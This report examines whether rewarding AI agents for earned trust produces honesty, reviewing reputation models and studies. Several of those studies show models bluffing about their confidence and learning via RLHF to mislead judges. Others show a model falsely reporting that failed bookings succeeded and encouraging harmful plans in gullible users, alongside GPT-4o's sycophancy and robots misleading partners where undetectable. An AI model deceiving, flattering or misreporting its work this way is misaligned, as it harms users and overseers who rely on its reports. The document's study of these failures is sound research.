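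In the models so far, people can eventually compare what the agent said or did with the facts, at least roughly. *Bad Reputation* (Ely and Välimäki, 2003) shows what can happen when they can't. In the model, as *Lecture 10* (Wolitzky, 2024) presents it, a car is equally likely to need a tune-up or a new engine, and only the mechanic can tell which. A good mechanic wants what is best for the motorist, while a bad one always replaces the engine. Motorists can see which repairs earlier customers got but never learn whether those repairs were necessary.

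Suppose a mechanic has replaced so many engines that one more would convince everyone that he is bad. If he is good, he will do a tune-up on the next car even if it needs an engine. Motorists foresee this and stay away. But then replacing the previous engine would already have lost him his customers, so he would have avoided replacing that one too, and motorists would have stayed away then. The same reasoning applies to every earlier customer, back to the first, so nobody ever hires him, even if almost everyone thinks he is good.

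The market collapses only if the mechanic is patient enough. If his payoff is 1 for the right repair and −2 for the wrong one, it collapses for discount factors above 0.75, assuming that motorists always hire a mechanic who has proved that he is good. Without that assumption, some motorists may hire him occasionally, but his average payoff still falls towards zero as he becomes more patient. Patience guaranteed a high reward in Fudenberg and Levine's model, but here it makes the mechanic too eager to look good.

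*When is Reputation Bad?*, by Ely, Fudenberg and Levine, identifies two main conditions for this loss. Customers must be free to stay away, and everything that would make them want to hire the agent must risk looking like a sign of bad character. Adding mechanics who always make the right repair helps only if they far outnumber the bad ones. Ely and Välimäki found that the loss can be avoided if customers also care about the long run, as a taxi company that uses the same garage for years might.

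Rewarding an agent only for trust makes this problem worse. The good mechanic, like Morris's adviser, cares about serving people well. An agent that wants only trust doesn't, so it would do a tune-up on every car from the first day, even those that need a new engine. The most direct remedy is to let clients find out afterwards what they needed, because a necessary engine replacement would then count in the mechanic's favour.

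### When the audience's belief is the whole payoff

The prospects for honesty are good if the reward is people's belief that the agent is of the honest type, and they correctly anticipate what each type will do. In the equilibria that Cripps and colleagues study, an honest type can expect this belief to rise or stay level over time, and an opportunist can expect it to fall or stay level. An opportunist therefore can't expect to gain trust by deception. It does best by copying the honest type so closely that people can't learn which type it is, which in practice means telling the truth wherever they might check.

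This doesn't protect beliefs about the agent's skill. In Bengt Holmström's 1982 model of careers, which Wolitzky also describes, employers pay workers according to how able they think each one is, so workers put in extra effort to look more able. Employers expect the effort and allow for it, so they aren't fooled, but a worker who stopped would look less able than they were.

Exaggeration could work in the same way. Suppose clients expect every bookkeeper to overstate its accuracy by 5 points. A bookkeeper that is 90 per cent accurate but claims 95 gets credit for 90, which is no more than it deserves. If it honestly reports 90, it gets credit for only 85. A wary audience can therefore deny a liar any undeserved credit and still penalise honesty, much as it does with experts who want to look well informed.

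An agent's incentive to be honest also depends on how the truth comes out. Simon Board and Moritz Meyer-ter-Vehn modelled a firm that earns what customers believe its quality is worth and decides how much to invest in improving it. If customers learn only from breakdowns that prove low quality, firms with a good reputation keep investing to protect it, while firms with a bad one may give up. The pattern reverses if customers learn only from breakthroughs that prove high quality, and firms with the best reputations stop investing. Discovered lies resemble breakdowns, and if the comparison holds, an agent paid in trust has most reason to be honest when people already trust it, as stated in the five-step argument, but a distrusted agent may see little point in reforming.

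Most of the other dangers return once the agent has a second goal. It then has a reason to wait for the important moment (like Sobel's enemy), to stop pretending near a known end (like the ordinary chain store), and to exaggerate to make sales (like Pei's senders). Suppose a betrayal would bring it a one-time benefit other than trust and would certainly be exposed. With the earlier figures, the lost trust would be worth 0.30 × 19 = 5.7 at a discount factor of 0.95, or about eight periods of normal trust. At 0.99, it would be worth 29.7, or about 42 periods.

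Trust can't fall below zero, which limits that loss but not the gain from a betrayal. A bookkeeper that handles petty cash can gain little by cheating, but one that clients trust enough to run their payroll can gain a great deal. If the agent wants anything besides trust, years of honest work may eventually put it in a position where it would gain more from betrayal than it would lose.

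## Examine the case where trust is measured by delegation

A client who lets a bookkeeper run the payroll shows trust, whatever they might write in a survey, so counting delegated tasks is an attractive way to measure it. *The Confidence Game*, published in October 2026 by Raghu Arghal, Saswati Sarkar and Shirin Saeedi Bidokhti of the University of Pennsylvania, models an agent rewarded this way. The agent earns a fee each time a user delegates a task to it, whether or not it does the task well. Before the user decides whether to delegate, the agent tells them how confident it is.

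### How the game works

The agent has two fixed traits that the user can't see. It is either honest, and always reports its true confidence, or strategic, and reports whatever earns it the most fees. Its ability is also either high or low. In the experiments, a high-ability agent finds 80 per cent of tasks easy and a low-ability one only 20 per cent. Both succeed at 85 per cent of easy tasks and 15 per cent of hard ones.

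There are two rounds, and each goes like this:

1. The agent privately learns whether the task is easy or hard for it.
2. It reports high or low confidence.
3. The user either delegates the task, for a fee of 0.10, or does it themselves.
4. A user who delegated sees whether the agent succeeded. A user who didn't learns nothing about how the agent would have done.
5. The user updates their beliefs about the agent's honesty and ability by Bayes' rule.

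A finished task is worth 1 to the user. The user can always do it themselves, but that takes effort worth 0.50, so delegating is better only if the agent's chance of success is above 60 per cent. The user wants to hand over the easy tasks and keep the hard ones, while a strategic agent wants the fee for both. An agent that claims high confidence on a hard task is bluffing, which is a lie in the strict sense.

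### Why full honesty breaks down

Arghal and colleagues prove that fully honest reporting is not an equilibrium in either round. If the user believed that every agent, even a strategic one, reported truthfully, they would take high confidence to mean an easy task. Easy tasks fail 15 per cent of the time whoever does them, so the user would put any failure down to bad luck. A strategic agent with a hard task could then claim high confidence, collect the fee and keep its reputation. Admitting low confidence would earn it nothing now and would make it look less able, because less able agents get more hard tasks. The agent would therefore bluff, which contradicts the user's belief that every agent is truthful.

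Failures damage a reputation for honesty only if the user expects some bluffing. Take a user who is 70 per cent sure that the agent is honest and 50 per cent sure that it is able. If a task fails after a high-confidence report, Bayes' rule gives:

| Share of hard tasks on which strategic agents bluff | User's belief in honesty after the failure |
|---|---|
| 0% | 70% |
| 33% | 45% |
| 100% | 26% |

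This is an extreme case of lies that pass as mistakes, because a user who expects no lies has no chance of recognising one.

### Robust, fragile and exposed reputations

How often a strategic agent bluffs depends on what one delegated task could do to its reputation. Arghal and colleagues work this out for a user who expects strategic agents to bluff on every hard task and who still delegates after a high report:

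- A robust reputation survives a failure. The agent bluffs on every hard task, however much it cares about the future.
- A fragile reputation survives a success but not a failure. The agent bluffs on every hard task if it cares enough about today's fee, and on some of them otherwise.
- An exposed reputation doesn't survive even a success, because the confident report itself looks too much like a bluff. The agent bluffs on every hard task if today's fee matters more to it than the next one, and on some of them otherwise.

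With the numbers above, a user who is 50 per cent sure of the agent's ability delegates only if they are at least 44 per cent sure of its honesty. The agent's reputation is fragile if they are between 44 and 88 per cent sure of its honesty, and robust above that. If the user is 90 per cent sure of the agent's ability, its reputation is robust even if they think the agent is probably dishonest. With these numbers, a reputation is exposed only when the user is almost certain that the agent lacks ability.

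This fits poorly with the five-step argument, in which an agent stays honest to protect its good reputation. Here the agents with the best reputations bluff on every hard task, because one failure can't hurt them.

An agent can also under-report, claiming low confidence on an easy task. In equilibrium this happens only if the user thinks the agent is more likely to be strategic than honest and takes its reports to mean roughly the opposite.

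### How impatient the agent must be to bluff every time

Arghal and colleagues weight the first round's fee by δ and the second round's fee by 1 − δ. A higher δ therefore means less patience in their model but more patience in the earlier calculations, where δ is the discount factor. This report uses m, the present weight, for their δ.

Suppose the bookkeeper has a fragile reputation and a hard task, with a 15 per cent chance of success. The client will delegate again after a success or an honest low report, but not after a failure. Counted in fees, the bookkeeper can expect:

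- if it bluffs: m + 0.15(1 − m)
- if it admits low confidence: 1 − m

Bluffing earns more than telling the truth if m is above 0.85/1.85, or about 0.46. At m = 0.65, for example, a bluff is worth 0.70 of a fee and the truth 0.35. At m = 0.25, a bluff is worth 0.36 and the truth 0.75.

A bookkeeper with m below 0.46 still bluffs sometimes. If strategic agents stopped bluffing, clients would put failures down to bad luck again, and bluffing would carry no penalty. The bookkeeper therefore bluffs just often enough to leave the client undecided about whether to delegate again after a failure. For the client who is 70 per cent sure of its honesty and 50 per cent sure of its ability, that means bluffing on 33 per cent of hard tasks. At m = 0.25, this client forgives 61 per cent of failures and delegates again, which makes bluffing and telling the truth equally profitable. A more patient bookkeeper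 would bluff just as often, but the client would forgive more of its failures (94 per cent at m = 0.05).

The second round can also stand for the whole future of a longer relationship. The present weight then equals 1 minus the ordinary discount factor, so a threshold of 0.46 corresponds to a discount factor of about 0.54. The agents in most of the earlier examples, with discount factors of 0.95 or 0.99, are far more patient than that but would still bluff some of the time.

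### A language model in the agent's place

Arghal and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in 2025, play the agent. They told it that it was strategic and able and that it should maximise its weighted fees. They also told it how likely it was to succeed and what the user believed about it. A formula took the place of a human user. In about 4,000 answers, the model claimed high confidence on 56 per cent of the tasks that it had an 85 per cent chance of failing, and low confidence on fewer than 2 per cent of the easy ones.

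These are the average shares of hard tasks on which it bluffed:

| Present weight (m) | Robust, predicted | Robust, observed | Fragile, predicted | Fragile, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 100% | 55% | 57% | 57% |
| 0.25 | 100% | 64% | 57% | 59% |
| 0.45 | 100% | 58% | 57% | 53% |
| 0.65 | 100% | 75% | 100% | 69% |

With a fragile reputation, the model bluffed more once the present weight passed the threshold, as the theory predicts. But it did the same with a robust reputation, when a failure would have had no consequences for it. The close match in the fragile columns also overstates the theory's accuracy. Below the threshold, the predicted rates for individual combinations of beliefs ranged from 14 to 93 per cent, while the observed rates stayed between 52 and 62 per cent.

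The model seems to have held back from bluffing because it misjudged the user. When the user was certain to delegate after a high report, the model put the chance at 68 per cent on average. When a robust reputation guaranteed it the next fee, it expected less than half of that fee. A model that predicted its users' behaviour more accurately would presumably bluff more.

The bluffing rate ranged from 56 to 86 per cent across five versions of the prompt, depending on the wording, and the headline figure is the lowest of these. All five also included a statement that a strategic agent's report need not match the truth, which comes close to permission to lie.

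In a second test, the model had to judge its own chances. It answered 478 maths questions, some more than once, both with a plain prompt and inside the game:

| Measure | Asked plainly | Asked in the game |
|---|---|---|
| Average stated confidence | 0.822 | 0.858 |
| Share of answers that were right | 0.726 | 0.665 |
| Overconfidence gap | 0.096 | 0.192 |
| Extra confidence when right than when wrong | 0.285 | 0.139 |

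The overconfidence gap doubled, but nearly two-thirds of the increase came from worse answers and the rest from higher stated confidence. Arghal and colleagues could not establish why the answers got worse. The last row is better evidence of strategic reporting, because it shows that the model's confidence became a much poorer guide to whether it was right. More than half of its reports in the game were exactly 1.0, or complete certainty.

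### What the bluffs cost the user

An honest agent would let the user delegate exactly the easy tasks. Arghal and colleagues compared the user's gain from such an agent with the gain under the bluffing they had measured. A user who believes every report loses 68 per cent of the gain from an honest agent. Information missing from the reports accounts for 71 per cent of that loss, so even a user who knew exactly how often the agent bluffs couldn't recover that part.

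A simplified case shows why. Suppose half the tasks are easy, and the agent claims high confidence on 98 per cent of the easy tasks and 56 per cent of the hard ones. Of the tasks on which it claims high confidence, only 64 per cent are easy and it succeeds at just under 60 per cent, slightly too few for delegation to be worthwhile. A user who knows all this will do every task themselves. That user avoids being fooled by the bluffs but also loses the benefit of delegating the easy tasks.

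Something similar happens with real people. *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) found in an experiment that telling people how well an AI's confidence matched its accuracy helped them notice when the match was poor. But they then relied on the AI too little, and their decisions got no better.

Greater ability reduces the harm but does not eliminate it. If every agent is strategic and fewer than 64 per cent are able, a user who believes their reports is worse off than with no AI. Even if all of them are able, the user loses 36 per cent of the possible gain.

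The 68 per cent figure is less solid than the bluffing rates. The experiments covered only the first round, and the calculation assumes that strategic agents bluff on every hard task in the second, where about two-thirds of the loss occurs. It also assumes that less able agents bluff as often as able ones, although in a separate check the model bluffed 11 points less often when told that it was less able.

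### How far the result reaches

The game closely matches a reward that counts only delegated tasks. It doesn't fit a reward based on whether clients say, a year later, that they still trust the agent, because the fee in the game never depends on how the work turned out.

With only two rounds, the user sees at most one result before the last decision, and a strategic agent has no reputation left to protect in the last round. The user is also short-sighted, and never delegates a task just to learn about the agent. A firm hiring a long-term bookkeeper would probably start with a few jobs it can check. Arghal and colleagues expect a user who thinks ahead to experiment this way, which would make unseen outcomes matter less.

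The honesty theorem also depends on which equilibria Arghal and colleagues count. They exclude any in which both sides could do better by playing the final round differently. Without that restriction, they found a case in which the agent reports truthfully. The user stops delegating for good after a high report but delegates again after a low one, so admitting doubt earns the agent as much later as bluffing earns it now. The agent is then indifferent between the two, which is a weak basis for honesty.

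The language model was following an instruction to maximise fees. Its answers are evidence of what a model does with that goal, but they don't establish whether training on delegation would produce it.

### What could bring honesty back

A longer record would quickly expose constant bluffing. An honest agent succeeds at 85 per cent of the tasks it is confident about. An agent that finds half its tasks easy and bluffs on the rest succeeds at 50 per cent. After about nine delegated tasks, the evidence from its record typically favours bluffing over honesty by 20 to 1. But if the agent bluffs on only one hard task in ten, its success rate is 79 per cent, and evidence that strong takes about 200 tasks.

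A long record doesn't remove the original problem, because a user who became sure of the agent's honesty would start to excuse its failures again. One way round this is a fixed rule that allows no excuses. Suppose the relationship has no known end, and the user dismisses the agent for good the first time it fails at a task it was confident about. With δ as the ordinary discount factor again, an honest, able agent can expect total fees, counted from today, of

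V = 0.8 / (1 − 0.88δ).

A bluff on a hard task brings one fee now and has an 85 per cent chance of losing the agent all future work. Honesty is therefore the better strategy if 0.85δV is more than 1, which means a discount factor above about 0.64. For a less able agent, which has less future work to lose, the threshold is about 0.88. Neither agent would gain by hiding easy tasks. The rule is harsh, because the user dismisses an honest, able agent after about eight tasks on average and has to apply it even when they believe the failure was bad luck. The user can keep to the rule more easily if an equally good replacement is available. The theorem in *The Confidence Game* doesn't rule out this result, because it covers only two rounds.

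Letting users see outcomes without delegating wouldn't sustain full honesty in the two-round game. For example, the bookkeeper could attempt every task in the background, and the client could compare its work with their own. But a client who expects only honest reports would still put a failure down to bad luck, however many other results they had seen. Seeing those results would, however, give a distrusted agent the chance to prove itself. In the game, a user who distrusts the agent never delegates and so never learns anything that might change their mind.

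Making outcomes visible would also remove a motive for excessive caution, which may matter more when the agent is rewarded with reputation rather than fees. *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice* (2025) models an expert who cares about reputation and recommends either a risky action or a safe one. The outcome becomes visible only if someone takes the risky action. In a similar model by Fanny Camara and Nicolas Dupuis, the expert tends to advise against action because people then learn less about whether the advice was good. Rewarding an agent for looking skilled may therefore lead it to claim too little, even though rewarding it for delegation tempts it to claim too much.

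Feedback does make people more careful. Arghal and colleagues describe a pilot study by Achref Doula and others in which 180 people got feedback after every item and a score for their own decisions. They blindly accepted about half as many wrong recommendations as before. But the assistant's behaviour was fixed, so the study can't show whether more careful users make an agent more honest.

Competition might encourage honesty. *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (2026) shows in theory that when a person compares two chatbots, the better-informed one can have a reason to report the truth. Rewarding accuracy may not be enough if the same report also wins the agent permission to act. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) found that the agent's best report then differs from what it believes.

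No experiment has shown that any of these changes makes an agent rewarded for delegation fully honest. The nearest evidence, from simulated markets, is mixed. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) had GPT-5.1 play both experts and customers for 16 rounds. Experts could give a customer with a big problem a cheap treatment that wouldn't solve it, and charge for the expensive one. Customers saw their own payoffs, so they could tell when a treatment had failed. Experts told to maximise their own income tried to cheat almost every time, even when customers could recognise them from earlier rounds. The customers kept choosing low prices and didn't punish the cheating. But every agent knew which round would be the last, which in theory is enough to remove the incentive to protect a reputation.

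A record had more effect in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), where four language models acted as merchants and wrote product listings for six rounds. Complaints about false claims lowered a merchant's star rating, which reduced its sales. This penalty alone hardly changed how much the merchants invented. They invented much less when a fall in the rating also triggered a short note with instructions to watch their rating and sales and to reconsider whatever might have lowered them. When the note stayed in view afterwards, the two models that had lied most cut the false share of the claims they added by about 60 percentage points, though between 16 and 20 per cent of those claims were still false.

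## Compare the best policy with the one training finds

Lower ratings and sales alone hardly made the simulated merchants more honest. A penalty changes what an agent does only if the agent connects it with the behaviour that caused it. The calculations so far compared the rewards that different policies would earn, but a trained agent has no access to that comparison. It finds its policy by trial and error and may settle on a dishonest one even where honesty would earn more.

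### How training can miss an honest optimum

Training usually divides experience into episodes, and the agent learns only from the reward it receives before each episode ends. For a chat assistant, an episode is often a single conversation or answer. If a client gives the bookkeeper five stars and discovers much later that it invented one of the figures, the episode is already over, and the agent has learned only that inventing the figure earned five stars.

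Longer episodes help. Take the earlier figures again (honest trust of 0.70, 0.80 while lying, 0.40 after exposure and a monthly discount factor of 0.95). If the bookkeeper tells one lie in the first month of an episode, and any exposure comes by the second, honesty earns more only above these exposure probabilities:

| Length of the episode | Honesty wins if q exceeds |
|---|---|
| 1 month | never |
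| 2 months | 35% |
| 6 months | 7.8% |
| 12 months | 4.1% |
| No end | 1.8% |

So a designer can choose a high discount factor and still train an impatient agent, because rewards after the end of the episode have no weight. If exposure usually takes longer than the episode lasts, the agent will usually see no penalty in training, even for a lie that is certain to come out. But very long episodes make it hard to tell which statement caused a loss of trust, because the bookkeeper may have made thousands by the time trust falls.

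Training can also miss the best policy when lies are rarely exposed. Suppose a lie has a 2.5 per cent chance of exposure. If the episode never ends, the lie gains 0.10 and loses 0.025 × 5.7 ≈ 0.14 on average, so the agent should be honest. But an agent that tries the lie 20 times has a 60 per cent chance of never being caught. Even after 100 tries, there is a 28 per cent chance that its gains exceed its losses. Commercial training uses far more examples than that, so the problem is worst for lies that are very rarely exposed but do enormous damage when they are. Conversely, an agent whose first few lies are all exposed may give up lying even where lying is the better policy.

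An agent with perfect information could still get stuck, because training mostly makes small changes to what the agent already does and keeps the ones that raise the reward. Suppose a bookkeeper that always flatters its clients gets an average reward of 0.60, while one that is always honest gets 0.70 because clients have learned that they can rely on its word. A bookkeeper that mixes the two gets only 0.50, since its criticism annoys clients and they still can't rely on its praise. If the flatterer becomes slightly more honest, its reward falls and training pushes it back to flattery. It is at a local optimum, meaning its policy is better than every similar policy but not the best one available.

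A commenter on Kirchner and von Wendt's proposal raised this worry, comparing it to game-playing programs that pause the game for ever. In the commenter's example, an agent might quickly gain a fair amount of trust and then kill everyone at once, so that nobody could lower its rating. Von Wendt replied that total trust stops growing once everyone is dead. That is a good answer for an agent that finds the best policy, but he agreed that a real trust-maximiser could end up in a local optimum and that this would be tricky to avoid. Flattery seems a much more likely local optimum than mass murder, because it earns reward from the first conversation.

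### Robots that take trust into account

Some robotics researchers have built human trust into a robot's model of people, or into its reward. Guo, Shi and Yang (2021), in *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, simulated a robot that searches 15 sites for threats with a human partner. At each site, the robot scans for danger and recommends whether the partner should put on heavy protective gear. Trust is a number between 0 and 1 that rises when the advice proves right and falls when it proves wrong, with wrong advice counting twice as much. The less the partner trusts the robot, the more likely they are to do the opposite of what it recommends.

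If the reward counts only the mission, distrust doesn't lower it. When a partner does the opposite of what the robot advises, the robot can get them to wear the gear by advising against it. A partner with middling trust is harder to steer, so the robot does best by pushing trust away from the middle. Wrong advice does this fastest because it changes trust twice as much as right advice does. This asymmetry is the first step in the argument for honesty, but here it gave the robot a reason to mislead people.

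Guo and colleagues then added a bonus for each recommendation that turned out to be right, since right ones raise trust. These are the averages over 10,000 simulated missions for an accurate robot and a contrary partner. The mission cost combines injuries and lost time:

| Starting trust | Final trust without the bonus | Final trust with it | Mission cost without the bonus | Mission cost with it |
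|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 798 | 801 |
| 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.35 | 768 | 833 |

The bonus stopped the robot from misleading its partner in most situations. It barely reduced task performance when the partner trusted the robot at the start, and reduced it by about 8 per cent when they didn't. But at the last site the robot misled its partner again. Guo and colleagues attribute this to the lack of later encounters, a problem with any known end date. But their formula also shrinks the bonus from about 30 points at the first site to 0.04 at the last, so the robot got hardly any reward for trust there.

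The bonus depends on correct advice rather than on trust itself, so it is much harder to game than a survey. The robot's incentive to manipulate people also came from one assumption about them. When the robot's model instead assumed that distrustful partners would ignore it and use their own judgement, it gained nothing from distrust and didn't manipulate anyone. The researchers computed the robot's best policy by planning, so their results don't show what a robot would learn.

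In *ToP-ToM*, Yu, Serhan and Cangelosi (2023) did train their robot, using 8,000 simulated games of the card game Cheat. Players discard cards face down and may lie about what they are, and a challenge turns the cards over. The robot secretly knows whether the opponent is cheating and advises a partner on whether to challenge.

Here too, a distrustful partner tends to do the opposite of what the robot says. If the opponent is cheating, the robot can advise against a challenge. The partner then challenges, and the cards show that the advice was wrong. If the opponent is honest, the robot can advise a challenge. The partner then lets the move pass, so the cards stay face down and nobody learns that the advice was wrong.

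Yu and colleagues compared three rewards and counted how often the robot's wrong advice worked on a distrustful partner:

| What the reward counted | Cards turned over | Cards stayed face down |
|---|---|---|
| Cards only | 3,484 | 454 |
| Cards, and trust at all times | 1,338 | 1,547 |
| Cards, and trust while it was low | 192 | 1,468 |

Adding trust to the reward reduced manipulation by up to 58 per cent overall, but undetectable manipulation more than tripled. Yu and colleagues consider this a good balance, because the team keeps some of the benefit and the partner's trust survives. But it is a bad sign for lasting honesty, because the robot learned from the trust reward to mislead its partner when the cards would stay face down.

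These are counts, not rates, so they also depend on how often each robot met a distrustful partner. The partner was simulated, and its trust changed only when the cards were turned over, whereas real people might become suspicious without seeing them. Still, this is one of the few experiments in which a robot learned from a reward that included trust, and the policy it learned closely resembles being honest except where a lie is safe.

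A robot can also know that a person trusts it without being rewarded for that trust. *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* (Losey and Sadigh, 2019) defines a trusting person as someone who assumes that the robot's actions aren't meant to influence them. In one of its examples, a robot and a person set a table, and each would rather the other carried the plates. The robot could easily bring two plates at a time but brings one, so the person concludes that carrying is hard for it and fetches the rest. This raises the robot's reward from 2.4 to 2.8 and cuts the person's from 4 to 2. A person who suspected the motive, and had good reason to think that carrying was easy for the robot, would not be misled.

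Losey and Sadigh also tried the idea on ten volunteers, who balanced a pole on a screen with a virtual robot's help. When the robot deliberately unbalanced the pole at the start, the volunteers did more of the work. Their agreement that the robot shared their goal of keeping the pole upright fell from 5.60 to 3.45 on a seven-point scale, although the robot did have that goal. They still felt they understood the robot about as well as before. The researchers had programmed this trick by hand. It involved no false statements, so a check of what the robot said would have missed it.

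In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (2020), Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan had a machine learn its own way of influencing people. They trained a neural network to imitate how people choose, used reinforcement learning to train an opponent against this imitation, and then had the opponent play with real people. One of their three tasks was a repeated trust game, in which the machine decided how much to return. One version of the machine was trained to earn as much as it could, and another to share the earnings evenly. According to CSIRO, the Australian research agency where Dezfouli worked, the same method can build trust. The machine's goal, more than its skill in predicting people, determines what happens to those who trust it.

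*Adversarial Testing in LLMs* (2025) similarly tests whether an adversary can manipulate language models in a repeated trust task. An agent that earns trust from other AI systems might be earning it from models like these.

### Language models trained on approval

Most chat assistants are trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Usually, people judge a sample of answers, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and the assistant learns to produce answers that model scores highly.

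Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this makes answers better or only more convincing. They trained small models to answer questions about long stories and to write computer programs. Forty-five people then judged the answers, with three minutes for each story question and ten for each program, and earned more for judging correctly. Training barely changed how often the models were right, but it changed the judgements a lot:

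| Task | Rise in answers people approved | Rise in wrong answers people accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward made for the task | 6.0 points | 24.1 points |
| Stories, general reward | 9.4 points | 23.5 points |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 18.3 points |

The trained models defended wrong answers with cherry-picked or invented evidence and wrote programs that passed simple tests but failed harder ones. This gives the proposal's critics a very clear example of trust rising while reliability does not.

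But the experiment had serious flaws. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll, reports that the experiment's code cut the stories so short that 86 to 88 per cent of the questions became unanswerable. The model that scored the answers did not receive the stories. The assistant therefore couldn't learn to answer correctly and could only learn to persuade. When the three reran the experiment, the assistant gave the same letter, A or B, about 98 per cent of the time.

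Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the story experiments with a newer model, the full stories and a few other changes. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training (guessing would give 50), and the reward no longer rose at the expense of accuracy. They didn't repeat the part with human judges or retrain the programming model. According to a comment on *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, the forum version of their critique, Wen maintains that the original set-up was realistic.

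The size of Wen and colleagues' effect therefore deserves little weight, but the difference between the two experiments is informative. The assistant learned to persuade when neither it nor its judge could know the answer, and to be right when both could read the story. A bookkeeper that trains on bank balances is closer to the case where both could read the story, while one that trains on business plans is closer to the case where neither could know the answer.

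Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied feedback from users instead of paid judges. They trained the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, in conversations of one or two turns. In one setting, a user asks for a booking and the booking tool fails without the user seeing it. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to claim that the booking went through. A real traveller would find out by the day of departure, but the training ended long before then.

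The researchers tried using another model to filter out harmful conversations before training. This stopped the trained model from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but it learned instead to talk people out of travelling, for instance by raising doubts about the weather. This is harder to detect, and the user won't later discover a missing ticket.

In another setting, users asked a chatbot therapist about harmful plans, such as returning to drugs. Only 2 per cent of them were gullible and would reward encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from their background descriptions and encouraged their plans, while giving the others sensible advice. It scored no differently from the original model on tests for flattery and toxic language. Adding safety examples, which made up as much as three-quarters of the training data in some runs, improved some test scores but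 did little to reduce the harmful behaviour.

Williams and colleagues found the same tendencies in other models with up to 27 billion parameters. All the users were simulated, and some were implausibly easy to please. But the paper's argument requires only that a few such people exist, because the model learned to identify such users.

### The GPT-4o update

The best-documented case outside a laboratory is an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025. The model began to flatter users, confirm their doubts, feed their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI started withdrawing the update three days later.

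OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down. The company thinks that this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main reward signal that had kept flattery in check. Before the release, the standard tests looked good and a small group of users liked the new model, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the good test results and the users' response.

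In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't allowed for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It planned to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction.

The episode fits experiments showing that people like answers that take their side. It also somewhat supports the idea that a large audience notices problems a small one misses, since about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and the problem became obvious within days. But OpenAI made the correction, and nothing in its account suggests that users' ratings would have corrected the model if training had continued. The flattery was also blatant, so a subtler version might have stayed in use much longer.

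### A long job with a watchful supervisor

*LH-Deception* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied what happens when the consequences arrive within the same interaction. A language model played a consultant who completes 14 linked tasks for a start-up, from market research to a launch plan. A second model supervised the work, remembered earlier exchanges and kept a trust score between −1 and 1, starting at 0. Random events put the consultant under pressure, such as by wiping out part of the research data. A third model then read the whole record and marked every deception.

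The researchers tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025, with 20 runs each. The share of exchanges that contained deception ranged from 21 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4 to 79 per cent for DeepSeek V3-0324, and most of the deception was fabrication. Models that deceived more were trusted less. DeepSeek V3-0324's trust score ended below −0.75, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, which deceived in 25 per cent of exchanges, was trusted fairly highly.

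This supports the proposal's claim that deception reduces trust in the long run, at least with a supervisor who remembers what the agent said. It isn't proof, because the supervisor's score mixed honesty with reliability, and a model that invents data may do poor work in other ways. The supervisor was also an AI, and people check less thoroughly.

The results suggest that deceiving a quarter of the time earns more trust than deceiving three-quarters of the time. The most important comparison for lasting honesty is whether a completely honest consultant would have earned more trust than Gemini did. The results can't settle this, because even the most honest model deceived in a fifth of its exchanges.

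The consultants' behavior also improved little as the supervisor's trust in them fell. Xu and colleagues found that they often ignored the supervisor's feedback, and that small departures from the instructions grew into fabrications unless the supervisor intervened. In one case, the supervisor repeatedly told Gemini to identify its sources precisely. Gemini replied that it had accepted the feedback but kept citing them incorrectly. However, none of the models had been rewarded in training for the supervisor's trust, so there was no particular reason to expect its loss to change their behavior.

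A designer who wants to train on such long interactions will also need judges who read the whole record. The third model found 7.1 per cent more deceptions with the full history than with only the step right after each event. Some of the additional ones came several turns after the event that prompted them.

### Approval now and trust over time

None of this work trained an agent on the trust that real people place in it over months:

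| Work | What the reward counted | How far ahead it looked |
|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | Mission and correct advice | 15 sites, by planning |
| Yu and colleagues | Cards and simulated trust | Up to 10 rounds |
| Wen and colleagues | Imitated approval, or two simple program tests | One answer |
| Williams and colleagues | Simulated users' approval | One or two turns |
| OpenAI | Several signals, including users' approval | One response |
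| Xu and colleagues | Nothing, as there was no training | 14 tasks |

The language-model results are good evidence of what a reward for immediate approval teaches. When an agent is trained on ratings given right after each answer, its reward depends little on whether its statements hold up. A designer who uses such ratings as a stand-in for trust should expect flattery and hidden errors. A reward based on trust a year later would penalise the false booking, because the traveller would remember it.

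It wouldn't necessarily penalise the advice not to travel, which the user may never recognise as a trick. A longer horizon also allows plans that span several conversations, such as making people dependent on the agent or earning their trust in order to betray it later. Williams and colleagues expect manipulation to become more effective as methods for long-horizon training improve. They saw no significant increase in harm when they trained over as many as ten steps instead of one or two, but the training was too unstable for this result to be conclusive.

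The robots' behavior is the closest thing to a preview of what training would find. When their reward included trust, they misled people less where the deception would show, but the card-playing robot misled people more where it wouldn't show. If language models respond the same way, a long-horizon reward would remove false bookings and invented bank balances but leave bad advice that nobody can trace.

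### When the agent acquires a different goal

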